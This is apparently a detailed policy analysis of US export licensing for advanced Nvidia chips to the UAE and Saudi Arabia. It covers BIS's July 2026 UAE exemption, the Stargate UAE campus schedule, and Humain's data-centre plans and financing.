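Humain's figure is best treated as an upper limit on the GB300's power use per chip. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reported that Humain would start with Blackwell Ultra, the generation that includes the GB300, and add Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems in 2027. Those systems may need more power per chip, and "up to 84 MW" may include spare capacity.

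Filling 1 GW would take roughly 320,000 to 530,000 GB300s, or nine to fifteen authorisations of the size that G42 received. Each company's authorisation therefore covers roughly 65 to 110 MW. G42's could not have filled the first 200 MW of the Abu Dhabi campus by itself, so the remaining chips had to come through American companies' licences or a change in the rules.

Humain's mix of 27,000 chips is below its allowance of 35,000, but it may still need a bigger licence before it finishes if Commerce counts chips by performance. Each Vera Rubin chip would then use up more of the allowance than a GB300.

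### The UAE's exemption of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS upgraded the UAE's status in the export rules, with immediate effect. It removed the country from group D:4, which had brought it under the 2023 licence requirement, and from D:3, which covers chemical and biological weapons concerns. It then added the UAE to group A:5, whose members can receive many sensitive goods under a standing exemption called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). An exporter using STA doesn't need a licence for each transaction but must meet conditions on certification, notification and record-keeping. STA can cover some military items and satellites, as well as equipment for oil production, desalination and nuclear power.

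BIS still applied the licence requirement for AI chips mainly by country group, so moving the UAE to A:5 would have let almost any buyer there import the chips without a licence. To prevent this, BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted a list of recipients. It also used this list to limit STA.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Other goods under STA | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
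| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | Does not cover state-owned companies or contractors |
| G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No expiry date |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | No | No | BIS "intends to favorably review" licence applications |
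| Other companies | No | No | May apply to join the list |

The exemption has no limit on quantity, so the 35,000 ceiling no longer limited G42's new orders. It applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list, so G42 can't use it to buy chips for an unlisted Emirati company. BIS also kept its separate prohibitions on particular users and uses, which apply even to listed companies.

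It is less clear whether the security conditions still apply. The US government can attach conditions to a licence, but not in the same way to a shipment made without a licence, and the published list contains no security or reporting requirements for chips. G42 may still be bound by promises it made for its earlier authorisation. Morgan Lewis expects the existing compliance arrangements to shape what the US government asks of other companies in the region.

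#### Who decides, and the April deadline

A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, but does not need anyone's consent. The departments of Defense and Energy have no formal role, although the Diffusion Rule would have required their agreement for validated companies. The new procedure is faster for the applicant, but it relies heavily on one political appointee's judgement.

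G42 and Core42 may have to go through this procedure soon. They must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, or apply to keep their status. BIS did not define the phrase, as Morgan Lewis pointed out. It could mean registering a company in Delaware, moving the headquarters, or selling control to American owners. Registering in Delaware would only require paperwork, but after a sale the UAE would no longer control its national AI champion.

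The deadline matters more to G42 than the original limit of 35,000 chips, because missing it would mean the company needed a licence again. On 6 December 2026, the deadline was four months away.

#### Why Saudi Arabia was not included

BIS did not say why it left Saudi Arabia out, but its reasons for favouring the UAE were specific to that country. In 2024 the United States had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner, a status that only India then shared. BIS also cited the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American war on Iran that began in February 2026, its export controls, and its position as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also linked the decision to the UAE's growing importance to American strategy on Iran.

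Saudi Arabia lost nothing in July, but it stayed under the 2023 licence requirement while Washington eased the rules for the UAE. The requirement also applies to American companies operating in Saudi Arabia. This affects Humain's business, since The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 MW of the new capacity was for an unnamed US customer. In Abu Dhabi, the same customer might not need a licence. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if Washington extends similar treatment to other Gulf states.

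### Investment in return for chips

The US and UAE governments openly connected the chips with Emirati investment. On the day of the November 2025 approvals, Al Otaiba welcomed the decision and listed UAE investments in American data centres, energy systems, chip factories and critical minerals (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, 2025). In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) reported that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise under the May 2025 framework to match its domestic data centres with investment in American ones.

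The July regulation, however, does not tie G42's exemption to investment. If Emirati funds spend less than they promised, G42 would keep the exemption unless Washington revoked it or let it expire in April. Washington can therefore enforce the promise politically, but neither side has a clear idea of how much investment is enough.

American companies have also invested in the UAE. Semafor reported that Microsoft would have spent more than $7.3 billion there between 2023 and the end of 2025, including its stake in G42, and planned to spend another $7.9 billion by 2030. Microsoft therefore has a large interest in the success of G42's applications, which makes Smith's assurances about G42 somewhat less credible.

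### The dispute over the approvals

#### Can G42 and Humain keep the chips secure?

Elizabeth Dent argued against relying on Gulf assurances in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, which The Washington Institute published a week after Huang's resignation. She warned that China could gain access through a contractor or a cloud customer without acquiring a chip, and that a trusted partner might not notice. G42 has publicly renounced its Chinese links, but Dent wanted independent verification of its ownership, partnerships and operations. She thought Saudi Arabia's case was getting harder to make because the kingdom continues to work with both American and Chinese technology companies.

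Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, had already answered critics of the July rule, dismissing some of the commentary as "inaccurate" and arguing that the new status would make AI more secure (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Smith had earlier said that G42 had made "enormous progress" on the systems it needs to comply with US law.

Both men may be right, but they have a stake in the answer, and Dent was asking for independent evidence. BIS could provide some by publishing the conditions and its monitoring results. American ownership of many of the data centres is a partial safeguard because it leaves fewer chips with companies whose Chinese connections worry Washington. The July rule weakened that safeguard by letting G42 import any number of chips for itself.

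#### Did the Trump family's business affect the decision?

The other dispute concerns an earlier $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance by MGX, the investment firm whose applications BIS promised to favour. MGX paid in USD1, a stablecoin (a digital token meant to hold a constant value, here one dollar) from World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. CNBC reported in *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) that the purchase brought the new token a great deal of business.

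Senator Elizabeth Warren called the July rule "corrupt". She said the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty. Citing Trump's financial disclosure, she said he had made $263 million in connection with that deal. The same day, she and other Senate Democrats called for hearings into whether the investments had influenced decisions on chips and arms sales.

Commerce attributed the rule to the UAE's defence partnership and its help in the war on Iran. CNBC noted that the rule contains no evidence that the World Liberty dealings affected it, but nobody would expect a regulation to record an improper motive. A better argument for the administration is that its policy can plausibly be explained without such a motive. The Biden administration had already licensed Microsoft's chips for the UAE, the UAE had since supported an American war, and eight American companies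 received broader privileges than G42.

But these reasons apply to the country and do not explain why BIS singled out MGX in a sentence of the rule's introduction that has no legal force of its own. There may be an innocent explanation, because MGX is a major AI investor that has backed both OpenAI and Anthropic, but BIS didn't give one. Warren may be able to ask Lutnick for an explanation at his Senate hearing on 17 December.

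### How many chips have arrived

There is no public total of the chips delivered to either country. The firmest figure is from Microsoft, which said it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE by late 2025. That is the computing power of fewer than 2,000 GB300s. Microsoft's later licences allowed it to ship far more, but they do not show how many chips it delivered.

There is even less evidence for G42. In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the first 200 MW of G42's main computing cluster as "expected to operate in 2026". A site so close to opening would normally have many of its chips already, but this is an inference from the schedule, not a count of chips.

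Some Blackwell chips are running in Saudi Arabia. Humain has opened a cloud service there on Nvidia's B300 systems, with the Saudi Ministry of Commerce among its first customers. It reports that customers are using more than 90% of the capacity. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud* gave no number of chips but reported a plan to reach about 35 MW by mid-2027. At 2.1 to 3.1 kW per chip, that would power roughly 11,000 to 17,000 chips, less than half the number the US Commerce Department authorised in 2025.

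Dent wrote in November 2026 that the most advanced American chips were "now arriving" in the Gulf, but she linked to a year-old Reuters article about the authorisation, not any shipment. Her claim is still right in general, given Humain's cloud service, but it does not show how many chips have arrived. G42's exemption will make the number harder to track, because Commerce no longer has to approve a quantity before the company can import chips.

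## Abu Dhabi's 5-gigawatt AI campus

Many of the chips that the UAE can now import are meant for a data-centre campus near Abu Dhabi. The Emirati and US governments announced it in May 2025 as a 5 GW project covering 26 square kilometres. The first part is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that begins with two buildings with a combined capacity of 200 MW. On 6 December 2026 the buildings were almost finished, and nothing on the campus was running yet.

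### Who builds it, pays for it and runs it

G42, which is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, leads the project. Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, has invested in G42. Khazna Data Centres, a G42 subsidiary, is building the campus.

Six companies announced Stargate UAE on 22 May 2025, a week after the campus was announced. It is named after Stargate, a joint venture in which OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank are building data centres in the United States. SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025) describes most of the partners' roles.

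| Company | Role in Stargate UAE |
|---|---|
| G42 | Builds the cluster through Khazna and pays for the buildings; probably owns the chips |
| OpenAI | Operates the cluster with Oracle and uses its computing power |
| Oracle | Operates the cluster with OpenAI and provides cloud software |
| Nvidia | Supplies the GB300 systems |
| Cisco | Supplies networking and security |
| SoftBank | Partner, with no specific task in the announcement |

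G42 said it would fund the construction, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). It is less clear who will pay for the chips, which usually cost more than the building. In *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres, names G42 as the "likely" owner. It estimates that the full gigawatt will cost $37.9 billion, including $7.6 billion for the first 200 MW. Reuters has put the cost of the whole cluster at $30 billion.

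If Epoch AI is right, the Emirati company G42 will own chips that two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, operate. G42 would carry much of the financial risk and depend on OpenAI to keep the chips in use. It would also import them, and its exemption from US chip licences, unlike those of OpenAI and Oracle, is due to expire in April 2027.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the partnership also includes Emirati investment in Stargate's American sites, in line with the UAE's earlier promise of matching investment. OpenAI did not give an amount.

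### Who is entitled to the computing capacity

Besides reserving the campus's compute for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, the two governments agreed to strengthen "Know-Your-Customer" checks, according to the US Department of Commerce. These checks require a cloud company to establish who a customer is before renting computing power to it. G42 has its own compliance system for the chips, the Regulated Technology Environment, which it described as approved under BIS guidelines in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*.

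Emirati ministries and companies can use the campus as customers of an approved provider, but the published terms do not give them a share of their own. The partners have still promised the country broad access to AI. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said Stargate UAE would let every government agency and commercial institution connect its data to the world's most advanced models. OpenAI said the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", and IEEE ComSoc reported that an enhanced version would be free to everyone there.

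OpenAI also wants the cluster to serve users across the surrounding region. When the cluster is busy, its operators will have to choose which requests to process first, such as a question from Mumbai or a permit check in the UAE. They have not said publicly how they will divide its capacity.

### Electricity

The campus will use nuclear, solar and gas power. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimated that at full capacity it could draw power equal to as much as a quarter of the UAE's current demand. This implies a national demand of about 20 GW. The first 200 MW would add only 1% to that, and all of Stargate UAE would add 5%, so electricity supply is unlikely to delay the early phases.

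Supplying all 5 GW would be much harder. Data centres run day and night, so solar panels can meet their needs only with a lot of storage or with other power stations after dark. The gas and nuclear plants would have to supply much of the power.

### Construction compared with the schedule

In May 2025 the partners promised the first 200 MW "in 2026". Khazna began clearing land that June. By October it had bought all the equipment with long delivery times and expected to finish the full gigawatt within three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025).

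Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, set a tighter deadline in December 2025, when he said the first 200 MW would be "in place and ready" in the third quarter of 2026, as Kamel reported in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). By that December, more than 5,000 people were working on the site.

Khazna missed that deadline. On 8 December 2026 it announced that it had completed the two buildings and that the site was entering commissioning, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. During commissioning, engineers test the power, cooling and networks under load before customers can use them, which commonly takes weeks or months at a site of this size. A small part of the capacity could still open in 2026 as originally promised, but early 2027 seems more likely for most of it.

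| Date of statement | Source | What was due |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The six partners | 200 MW live in 2026 |
| October 2025 | Khazna | Full 1 GW within three years, so by late 2028 |
| December 2025 | Mubadala | 200 MW ready by the third quarter of 2026 |
| November 2026 | Epoch AI | 200 MW in December 2026; 1 GW in about January 2028 |
| 8 December 2026 | Khazna | No date; buildings complete and commissioning beginning |

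The Emirati embassy in Washington also gives a higher figure in *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, where it expects the first 500 MW of the campus in 2026. This is hard to reconcile with two buildings of 100 MW each. Even with Khazna's separate 100 MW data centre in Ajman, which Nagraj (2026) described in *UAE–US AI Campus* as also due for delivery, the total would be only 300 MW.

Epoch AI's dates are also uncertain. Its latest satellite image of the site is from November 2025, and it estimated the opening partly by comparing the two buildings with the one in Ajman, which was more than a year late. It forecast 1 GW by January 2028 on the assumption that work on the other eight buildings would begin around the end of 2025, perhaps staggered over several months. But Khazna said in December 2026 that it was only then mobilising for the next phase, which normally means bringing contractors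 and equipment to the site.

The first two buildings took about 18 months. If Khazna started all eight remaining buildings in January 2027 and built them at the same speed, it would finish in mid-2028. It could therefore still meet its target of late 2028, but it would have little time to build the phases one after another.

### A campus that may become several sites

The remaining 4 GW may not be built on the campus. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the project because of the Iran war, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Four of them said the project would now probably become a network of data centres across the country. The original site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. In April 2026, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target.

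The first phase is going ahead at its current site, with added protection against air attack. Officials were considering building later sites underground and putting the most sensitive computers inside mountains. Other likely measures include blast-resistant concrete, missile interceptors, and backup power and cooling.

G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned, but also that the details were "subject to continuous review". OpenAI reported "good progress". Neither company denied the plan to split up the campus. Reuters could not find out how close the authorities were to a decision, or how it would affect the cost and timetable.

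Splitting the campus would make it harder to destroy in one attack, but also harder to supervise. American officials would have to check security at several sites, and Khazna would have to connect each of them to power and fast networks. Training one large model across distant sites is also harder than training it in one place. Answering users' questions is easier to spread across sites, and the partners have mostly described this kind of work for the UAE.

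### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Abu Dhabi's crown prince and signed four agreements with Emirati bodies on 2 November, four days before the New York Times report about Huang. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) outlines the terms.

Under the most unusual agreement, the Abu Dhabi government is translating a set of regulations into a form that AI systems can read, so that OpenAI's models can check applications for permits and certificates. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they still make the final decision. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a pilot was already running on food imports.

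ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, agreed to use OpenAI's models across its operations, and Mubadala will use them to find investments and assess risks. Under the last agreement, OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, will work together for five years to sell AI to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools.

The agreements give the campus future customers but add no buildings or chips. ADNOC and the Abu Dhabi government will run OpenAI's models on computers inside the UAE, and the government's pilot already does. Since Stargate UAE was not yet open, the pilot's computers must be in another data centre, and the work could later move to the new cluster or expand into it.

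OpenAI was also looking for money in the region. Gulf funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) also linked the agreements to the fundraising. If Emirati funds take part, the UAE will be helping to finance the main tenant of its own data centre. This would give Abu Dhabi some influence over OpenAI, but it would lose money on both the investment and the data centre if OpenAI's business went badly.

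### What Nvidia and Washington could still disrupt

The effect of the events of November 2026 on the campus depends on which chips are already in the country. The analyst firm TrendForce estimated that a GB300 server with 72 chips uses about 140 kW, according to The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. At that rate, the first 200 MW could power about 103,000 chips, nearly three times the 35,000 that Commerce authorised for G42 in 2025.

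| Part of the project | GB300s needed at TrendForce's rate | Supply of chips | US permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 MW | About 103,000 | A first batch reached the UAE in May 2026; size not disclosed | G42 exempt until April 2027; OpenAI and Oracle exempt indefinitely |
| Other 800 MW of Stargate UAE | About 411,000 | No order announced | The same, but most deliveries would come after G42's deadline |
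| Other 4 GW | About 2.1 million | No order announced | Depends on who the buyers are |

The numbers for later phases are only a guide to their scale, because the operators will probably install newer chips. Epoch AI expects the last 800 MW to provide about 75% more computing power per megawatt than the first 200 MW, which would require chips more efficient than the GB300.

#### Chips already in the UAE

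Al Mubarak said in December 2025 that the UAE had a "couple of thousand" chips. This is about right if he was counting in GB300s, since Microsoft's older chips there had the computing power of fewer than 2,000 GB300s. On 8 May 2026 the UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that a first batch of advanced chips had arrived and more were on the way, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). The South China Morning Post identified them as Blackwell Ultra, the generation that includes the GB300.

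In remarks published by the UAE Embassy, Al Otaiba presented the delivery as part of the campus project. But in May, Khazna had not yet finished the buildings, so the chips were either stored or used elsewhere.

A new chief executive at Nvidia would make almost no difference to these chips, because their owner already has them and can keep using them, although it still needs software updates and spare parts. Slower licensing would not affect them either. Iranian missiles are a more obvious danger to them than anything that happened at Nvidia. A tighter US rule could also affect them, because American controls still apply after a chip leaves the United States. Washington could restrict who rents the computing power or forbid companies to service the machines.

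#### Chips for the rest of the first phase

A disruption in late 2026 could have most directly delayed the remaining chips for the first 200 MW. The buildings are complete and much of the money is spent, so every month without chips is costly.

Nvidia could delay the missing chips by putting another customer first. It had already sold its whole supply for the following year, so a buyer who lost its place in the queue could not easily get another. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that he assumed Nvidia would honour its existing Gulf contracts, probably with more attention to compliance and to checks on how customers use the chips. Such checks might slow a delivery but would not cancel it. The number of missing chips that G42 or its partners have under contract is not public.

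Slower licensing would have little effect before 6 April 2027, because G42 is exempt from licensing until then. The company has good reason to import as many chips as it can before that date. If it loses the exemption then, it might still be able to use its 2025 authorisation, but that covers only about a third of the chips the first phase needs.

Oracle and OpenAI will operate the cluster, and either could get around the deadline by buying the chips under its own exemption and renting the building from G42. G42 would lose ownership of the chips, the most valuable part of the project, but the data centre could still open. Epoch AI treats an arrangement with Oracle as a real possibility, since it says reported export agreements would let "G42 and/or Oracle" acquire 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

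A tighter export rule is the most serious threat to this group. BIS could end the exemption for G42 or for everyone in the UAE, and it has restricted exports with immediate effect before. Chips that had not yet shipped could then not be exported, regardless of what Nvidia had promised or who was running the company.

#### Later phases

The other 800 MW of Stargate UAE and the remaining 4 GW of the campus are exposed to all of these risks. In May 2025 the partners had not finalised plans beyond the first 200 MW. Khazna's preparations for the next phase suggest that they have since settled at least some of those plans, but do not show that chips have been ordered.

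Khazna has to start building a data centre about a year and a half before it can install the chips, so G42 must commit money to concrete and cooling without knowing what export rules will apply when the servers are ready. Slow licensing increases that risk even if BIS eventually approves every application. Investors may wait for export licences before they pay for the next building.

Nvidia's leadership also matters more for the later buildings than for the first phase. The later buildings depend on products that Nvidia has yet to deliver in large numbers, and on which countries it supplies first. They also need tenants that can pay, and many AI companies would have less to spend if Nvidia became more cautious with its money.

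A strict new rule could stop the later phases, but the UAE has spent comparatively little on them so far, so it would lose less money than it would on a finished building without chips. It is already reconsidering where to put most of their capacity, and can delay or shrink it while it waits to see what Washington does.

### What the partners said during the turmoil

From 12 to 23 November, neither G42 nor the Emirati government appears to have commented publicly on Huang's resignation. OpenAI had signed its agreements before the scandal broke. Nvidia's closest statement to a reassurance also came before the scandal. On 14 October, Ruth Berry of Nvidia said that AI plans in the Middle East "have not changed", but she was referring to the Iran conflict, according to Combs (2026), in *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*.

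G42 was probably sensible to stay silent. It had a working exemption, a deadline in April and a supplier under investigation in Congress, so it had little to gain from taking sides in an argument about Nvidia's chief executive. In May, Al Otaiba had said of American technology, "We are not hedging," which also made it hard for G42 to threaten to buy elsewhere.

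## Saudi Arabia's data-centre programme

Saudi Arabia wants more than 6 GW of AI computing capacity by 2034, which is more than the UAE plans for the whole Abu Dhabi campus. It has given most of this work to Humain, a company that was 18 months old when Huang resigned. Humain already has Nvidia chips serving customers, while nothing on the Abu Dhabi campus was running by 6 December 2026. But Humain's working capacity is small, and most of the large capacity figures in the Saudi programme are for plans without a US licence or a published contract.

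### Humain's owners, business and targets

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain in May 2025 with money from the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The PIF has since brought in Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. Aramco now holds 49% and the PIF 51%, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026), which put the contributions for future investment at SR9.9 billion (about $2.6 billion). Humain is still a state company, because the state also controls Aramco, but the PIF no longer has to support it alone.

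Humain works in four areas: data centres, cloud services, AI models and applications for businesses and government. Its models include ALLAM, which powers an Arabic chatbot. Data centres and cloud services need most of the chips. Humain can earn money from these services either by providing a site where another company runs the computers, or by running Nvidia chips itself and renting out the compute through its own service, Humain Cloud. Renting out compute gives Humain more control, but the company then has to pay for the chips and get them licensed.

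Humain also plans to find customers by investing in them. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said a planned venture fund of at least $10 billion would back only companies that agree to do part of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ people in the kingdom. "We don't do passive investments," he said, as quoted by Hancock (2026) in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*. This may help fill the data centres, but companies would pay some of their rent with money Humain had invested in them.

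Humain aims to supply 6% of the world's AI computing power by 2034, which Fortune (2025) reported would make it the third-largest provider after the United States and China. In September 2026 its target for 2030 was 1.9 GW, but two months later Arab News gave the target as 3 GW. Humain may have raised its target, or it may be counting something different, such as sites where tenants bring their own chips.

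### The Nvidia plans, from 2025 to 2026

Humain and Nvidia announced their first plan on 13 May 2025, during Trump's visit to Riyadh. According to NVIDIA (2025), Humain would build data centres of up to 500 MW over five years and fill them with "several hundred thousand" of Nvidia's most advanced chips. The first phase would be a supercomputer with 18,000 GB300s.

The announcement gave no price or delivery date for those 18,000 chips, and Humain was still arranging the purchase three months later. Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025) reported that by August Humain had approval from the Saudi regulator but not from the US government.

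HUMAIN (2025) announced a much larger plan on 19 November 2025, at an investment forum in Washington that Trump and the crown prince attended. The company planned to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over the next three years in Saudi Arabia and the United States, where it intended to develop data centres with an American company called Global AI. Humain did not say how many chips would go to each country or describe the total as an order.

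Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was one of two American companies that announced Saudi projects with Humain at the same forum. It agreed to develop a network of data centres in the kingdom, including one of at least 500 MW. This would be xAI's first large site outside the United States, and the company would use it to train its Grok models and run them for users. Humain gave no cost or opening date. It named xAI as its partner for the first 18,000 GB300s it had announced in May, so adding the two plans together would count those chips twice.

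The other company was Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which would deploy and manage up to 150,000 chips in an "AI Zone" in Riyadh. Humain described them all as Nvidia GPUs, but Amazon (2025) said they were AI accelerators that included its own Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's. Amazon's account is more reliable because it would run the data centre, so the number of Nvidia chips could be well below 150,000.

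Later that day the US Commerce Department authorised Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The first shipment reached Humain at the end of December. Amin, the company's chief executive, did not give its size, but he wrote on 29 December that he wanted everything running before the new year, according to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025). The short deadline suggests that either the shipment was small or he was very optimistic.

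Humain announced the most detailed plan on 22 October 2026, about two weeks before the Nvidia scandal. It covered about 27,000 chips and up to 84 MW of capacity. EconoTimes, citing The National, reported that this consisted of 14 MW of Nvidia's B300 systems, with about 6,000 chips, and 70 MW of newer Vera Rubin systems, with about 21,000. The B300 deployments were to begin in the last quarter of 2026. An unnamed American customer would get 50 MW of the Vera Rubin capacity in June 2027, and Humain Cloud would get the other 20 MW in July or August. The Vera Rubin projects still depended on final agreements. Humain did not make clear whether the 84 MW was part of its earlier targets or an addition to them.

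| Date | Chips or power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Up to 500 MW and several hundred thousand chips in five years | Intention |
| May 2025 | 18,000 GB300s as a first phase | Planned purchase; Humain still procuring in August 2025 |
| November 2025 | Up to 600,000 chips in three years, in Saudi Arabia and the US | Intention |
| November 2025 | At least 500 MW with xAI | Agreement to develop the site; no chip order announced |
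| November 2025 | Up to 150,000 chips managed by AWS, some of them Amazon's | Intention |
| November 2025 | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | US authorisation |
| December 2025 | First shipment of Nvidia chips, size undisclosed | Delivery |
| October 2026 | About 6,000 B300s, 14 MW | Deployment planned from late 2026 |
| October 2026 | About 21,000 Vera Rubin chips, 70 MW | Intention, subject to final agreements |

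### From 35,000 chips to 600,000

The US authorisation covers about 6% of the 600,000 chips, so the full plan needs many more licences. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* took the approval to mean that Humain's existing plans could go ahead without delay, which was true of the first 18,000 chips but not of the full plan.

How many more depends on where the chips go, because a chip that Humain installs in the United States doesn't need an export licence.

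| Share of the 600,000 going to Saudi Arabia | Chips in the kingdom | Chips beyond the 2025 authorisation | Further authorisations of 35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 600,000 | 565,000 | 17 |
| Half | 300,000 | 265,000 | 8 |
| A quarter | 150,000 | 115,000 | 4 |

Humain would not have to obtain all of the licences itself, because Amazon and xAI could apply for the chips that they own or operate, as Microsoft did in the UAE. The licence requirement for Saudi Arabia covers American companies too.

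The electricity figures also make it unlikely that Saudi Arabia will receive all 600,000 chips on time. Humain's October plan allows about 2.3 kW for each B300 and 3.3 kW for each Vera Rubin chip. At those rates, 600,000 chips would need between 1.4 GW and 2 GW. The lower of Humain's two targets for 2030 is 1.9 GW, but the chip plan is due to finish by late 2028. Humain must either have meant many of the chips for the United States or have set a timetable that its own building plans don't support.

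Even the modest October plan could exceed the authorised limit of 35,000 chips. The plan is for 27,000, but if these are in addition to the original 18,000, the total is 45,000. The American customer's 50 MW would hold about 15,000 of those, so if that customer gets its own licence, Humain needs permission for only 30,000.

That still might not be enough if Commerce counts chips by performance. The original 18,000 chips and the 6,000 B300s would leave room for about 11,000 more GB300s. Humain Cloud's 20 MW of Vera Rubin systems would contain about 6,000 chips, which would fit only if Commerce counted each as less than about 1.8 GB300s. Nvidia's chips have been improving faster than that. The GB300 has nearly four times the TPP of the H100. Unless the October plan includes the original 18,000 chips, Humain will probably need a larger authorisation by the summer of 2027.

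### What Humain has built

In August 2025 Humain expected to open data centres in Riyadh and Dammam in the second quarter of 2026, with an initial capacity of up to 100 MW. It now has computers serving customers, including the Nvidia B300 cloud and a set of chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that the AMD chips were live at the end of August 2026.

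The Nvidia cloud is probably the start of the October programme. Humain wants the cloud to reach about 35 MW by mid-2027, and the parts of the programme without a named outside customer add up to 34 MW. If the two are the same project, the B300 service will have about 6,000 chips when its first phase is complete, and may have fewer now. This is useful capacity for Saudi ministries and companies, but far below the 200 MW that Khazna is commissioning in Abu Dhabi. The original 18,000 GB300s remain unaccounted for.

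The larger Saudi sites are at earlier stages. Humain and its partner DataVolt have started building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Oxagon is part of Neom, the kingdom's huge development project in the north-west. In October, the Amsterdam-based cloud company Nebius became the first customer for Humain's Neom campus, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). That campus is probably the Oxagon site.

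In August 2026 Humain enlarged the Saudi contractor Al-Moammar Information Systems' data-centre project from 50 MW to 250 MW, to be built in phases, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW* (2026). In October Humain was still looking for a builder for Al-Saad, a 100 MW data centre in Riyadh. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimated the contract at $1 billion and reported an option to double the capacity.

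Humain has chosen a contractor for the infrastructure of a 6 GW campus. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) described the arrangement as "early contractor involvement", which usually means that the contractor helps with the design before the client commits to full construction. The choice suggests that Humain takes its 2034 target seriously, but it is still far from having 6 GW of data centres.

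Without that campus, the Oxagon, Al-Moammar and Al-Saad projects total 450 MW if none overlap. That is about a quarter of 1.9 GW, or 15% of 3 GW. Khazna built 200 MW in about 18 months, so Humain has time to build the rest by 2030, but it would have to start several projects of that size in the next two years. The kingdom has expanded quickly before. Hancock cited official figures that put its total data-centre capacity, for all purposes, at 68 MW in 2021 and 467 MW in early 2026. Humain's lower target for 2030, 1.9 GW, is about four times the early-2026 figure.

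### Paying for it

The Saudi government wants its companies to rely less on the state just as Humain is about to need much more money. Epoch AI estimated the cost of Stargate UAE at $37.9 billion per gigawatt, including the chips. At that rate, 1.9 GW would cost about $72 billion. Tenants such as xAI and Amazon could pay for some of the chips, but Humain and its lenders would still have to finance a large amount.

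The most recent funding came from another part of the state, the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra). On 8 November 2026, two days after the New York Times report about Huang, Humain signed two loan agreements with the fund worth up to $667 million in total. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293 million would buy GPUs for about 25 MW, and up to $373 million would pay for substations, power lines and grid connections that could eventually supply 1 GW.

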